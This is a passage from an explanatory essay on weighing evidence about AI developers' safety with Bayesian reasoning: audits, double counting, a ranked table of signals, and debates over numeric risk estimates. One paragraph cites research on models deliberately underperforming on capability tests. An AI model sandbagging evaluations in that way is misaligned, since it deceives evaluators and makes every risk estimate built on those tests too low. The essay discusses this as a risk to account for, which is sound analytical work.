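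A narrow audit can be as weak as a softened one. Suppose a completely honest auditor examines only the finished model, and so gives a favourable report to 80 per cent of unsafe developers and 90 per cent of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so a favourable report lowers the probability that a developer is unsafe only from 20 per cent to 18 per cent.

The assessor often won't know whether the report was softened. If the two possibilities seem equally likely, the chance of a favourable report is halfway between the honest and softened figures, which is 58 per cent for an unsafe developer and 94 per cent for a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.62, and the risk falls to 13 per cent. Finding out how the report was produced could move this estimate by about five points in either direction, and may be more useful than getting another report of the same kind.

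### Counting the same evidence twice

Under Bayes' rule, the assessor can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Suppose a public scorecard gives the developer a good grade because of its favourable audit. If the assessor treats the grade as a second audit and multiplies the odds by one-third again, the risk falls from 7.7 per cent to 2.7 per cent. But the grade only repeats the audit, so the risk should stay at 7.7 per cent.

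Most overlaps are partial, so the second signal should be weighed by how likely it was once the first was known. Suppose a second auditor relies on many of the same documents as the first and, after a favourable first report, would approve 80 per cent of unsafe developers and 95 per cent of safe ones. A second approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84, and lowers the risk from 7.7 per cent to 6.6 per cent.

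A shared flaw can affect many signals at once. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, discuss tests that understate what a model can do, because the testers made too little effort or the model deliberately underperformed. Every risk estimate based on such tests would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of this failure to matter more than any other input. Ten reassuring results from the same test method may therefore be little better evidence than one.

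The starting figure can cause double counting too. If the assessor chose 20 per cent because the developer depends on impatient investors, that figure already includes some of the effect of ownership, and raising it to 22 would count those investors twice.

### Ranking the main signals

Four questions help to decide how much a signal should count. The first is whether the signal shares causes with the feared outcome (Texas City's injury rate did not). The others are how hard the signal would be for an unsafe developer to fake, whether it comes from someone the developer can't influence, and how soon it goes out of date.

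How hard evidence is to fake directly affects its likelihood ratio. Suppose 90 per cent of safe developers and 80 per cent of unsafe ones publish a safety framework, because publishing one is easy. Publication then lowers the probability that a developer is unsafe only from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of safe developers, but only 10 per cent of unsafe ones, have at some point held back a finished model at great expense. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, and holding back a model lowers the probability from 20 per cent to 5.9 per cent.

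This ranking is a judgement about the release question, with the most useful signal at the top:

| Signal | Relevance | Cost of faking | Independence | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a finished model that endangers people other than its users | High | High, if the model was ready to sell | Low, unless an outsider confirms that it was ready | When leaders or finances change |
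| Audit of the whole company by an assessor it neither chose nor pays | High | High | High | Weeks for technical findings, longer for management |
| Safeguard failures and the company's response | High | Moderate, since it can hide failures | Low, unless outsiders found them | When the safeguards change |
| Report by an evaluator the company chose | Moderate to high | Moderate | Partial | Weeks or months |
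| Ownership, debts and funding terms | Indirect | High | High, if they appear in legal filings | Years |
| Published safety framework | Moderate | Low | None | At the next revision |
| No disasters so far | Low | Low, since luck is enough | Partial | With each more capable model |

In the illustration, the last three kinds of evidence each move the 20 per cent by only about two points. Ownership ranks above the other two because it is harder to fake and lasts longer. It would rank higher still if the question were about the developer's conduct in five years' time, because today's audit would be long out of date.

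The table omits capability test scores because they reveal little about what managers would do with a bad result. The scores also have limits as evidence about the model itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how far risk decisions can rely on these tests and how to keep the tests valid as AI systems change.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

One objection is that the assessor made up the inputs, and that careful arithmetic gives them undeserved authority. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case about forecasts of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster needs either similar past events or a reliable theory, and that for AI extinction there is neither, which leaves only "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of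 extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting expert at 0.38 per cent.

A good track record may not show whether a forecaster is accurate about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which was better.

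They object to using such forecasts in public policy, but accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. A developer's release decision is also much more ordinary than extinction. But part of the objection still applies, because nobody has counted how many developers would release a model that failed its own tests. The 20 per cent is a guess, and so are the audit's 30 and 90 per cent.

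Expressing a probability in words is not necessarily safer than giving a number. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recalls that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts of political events and found that rounding them into the broad categories that verbal expressions imply made them less accurate. However, those forecasts were about questions with clear answers, such as who would win an election. The study supports giving a number when there is some basis for one, but a guess about a secretive company is still a guess when it is given as a number.

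Putting numbers on confidence can also expose weak reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of a structured argument that a model could not help with cyber attacks. It had seven components, and 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the whole would have been only about 70 per cent (0.95⁷). Someone who called every component "very likely" could easily miss this. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying improved the argument.

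A range is more honest than a single figure. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range and describing the knowledge behind it, including how strong that knowledge is. If the assessor's starting figure could be from 10 to 30 per cent, an honest favourable report lowers it to between 4 and 12.5 per cent, while a favourable report under heavy softening lowers it only to between 9 and 27 per cent. The assessor should publish the range and explain that it depends heavily on a guess about softening, so that a reader who knows how the auditor was chosen and paid can substitute a better estimate.
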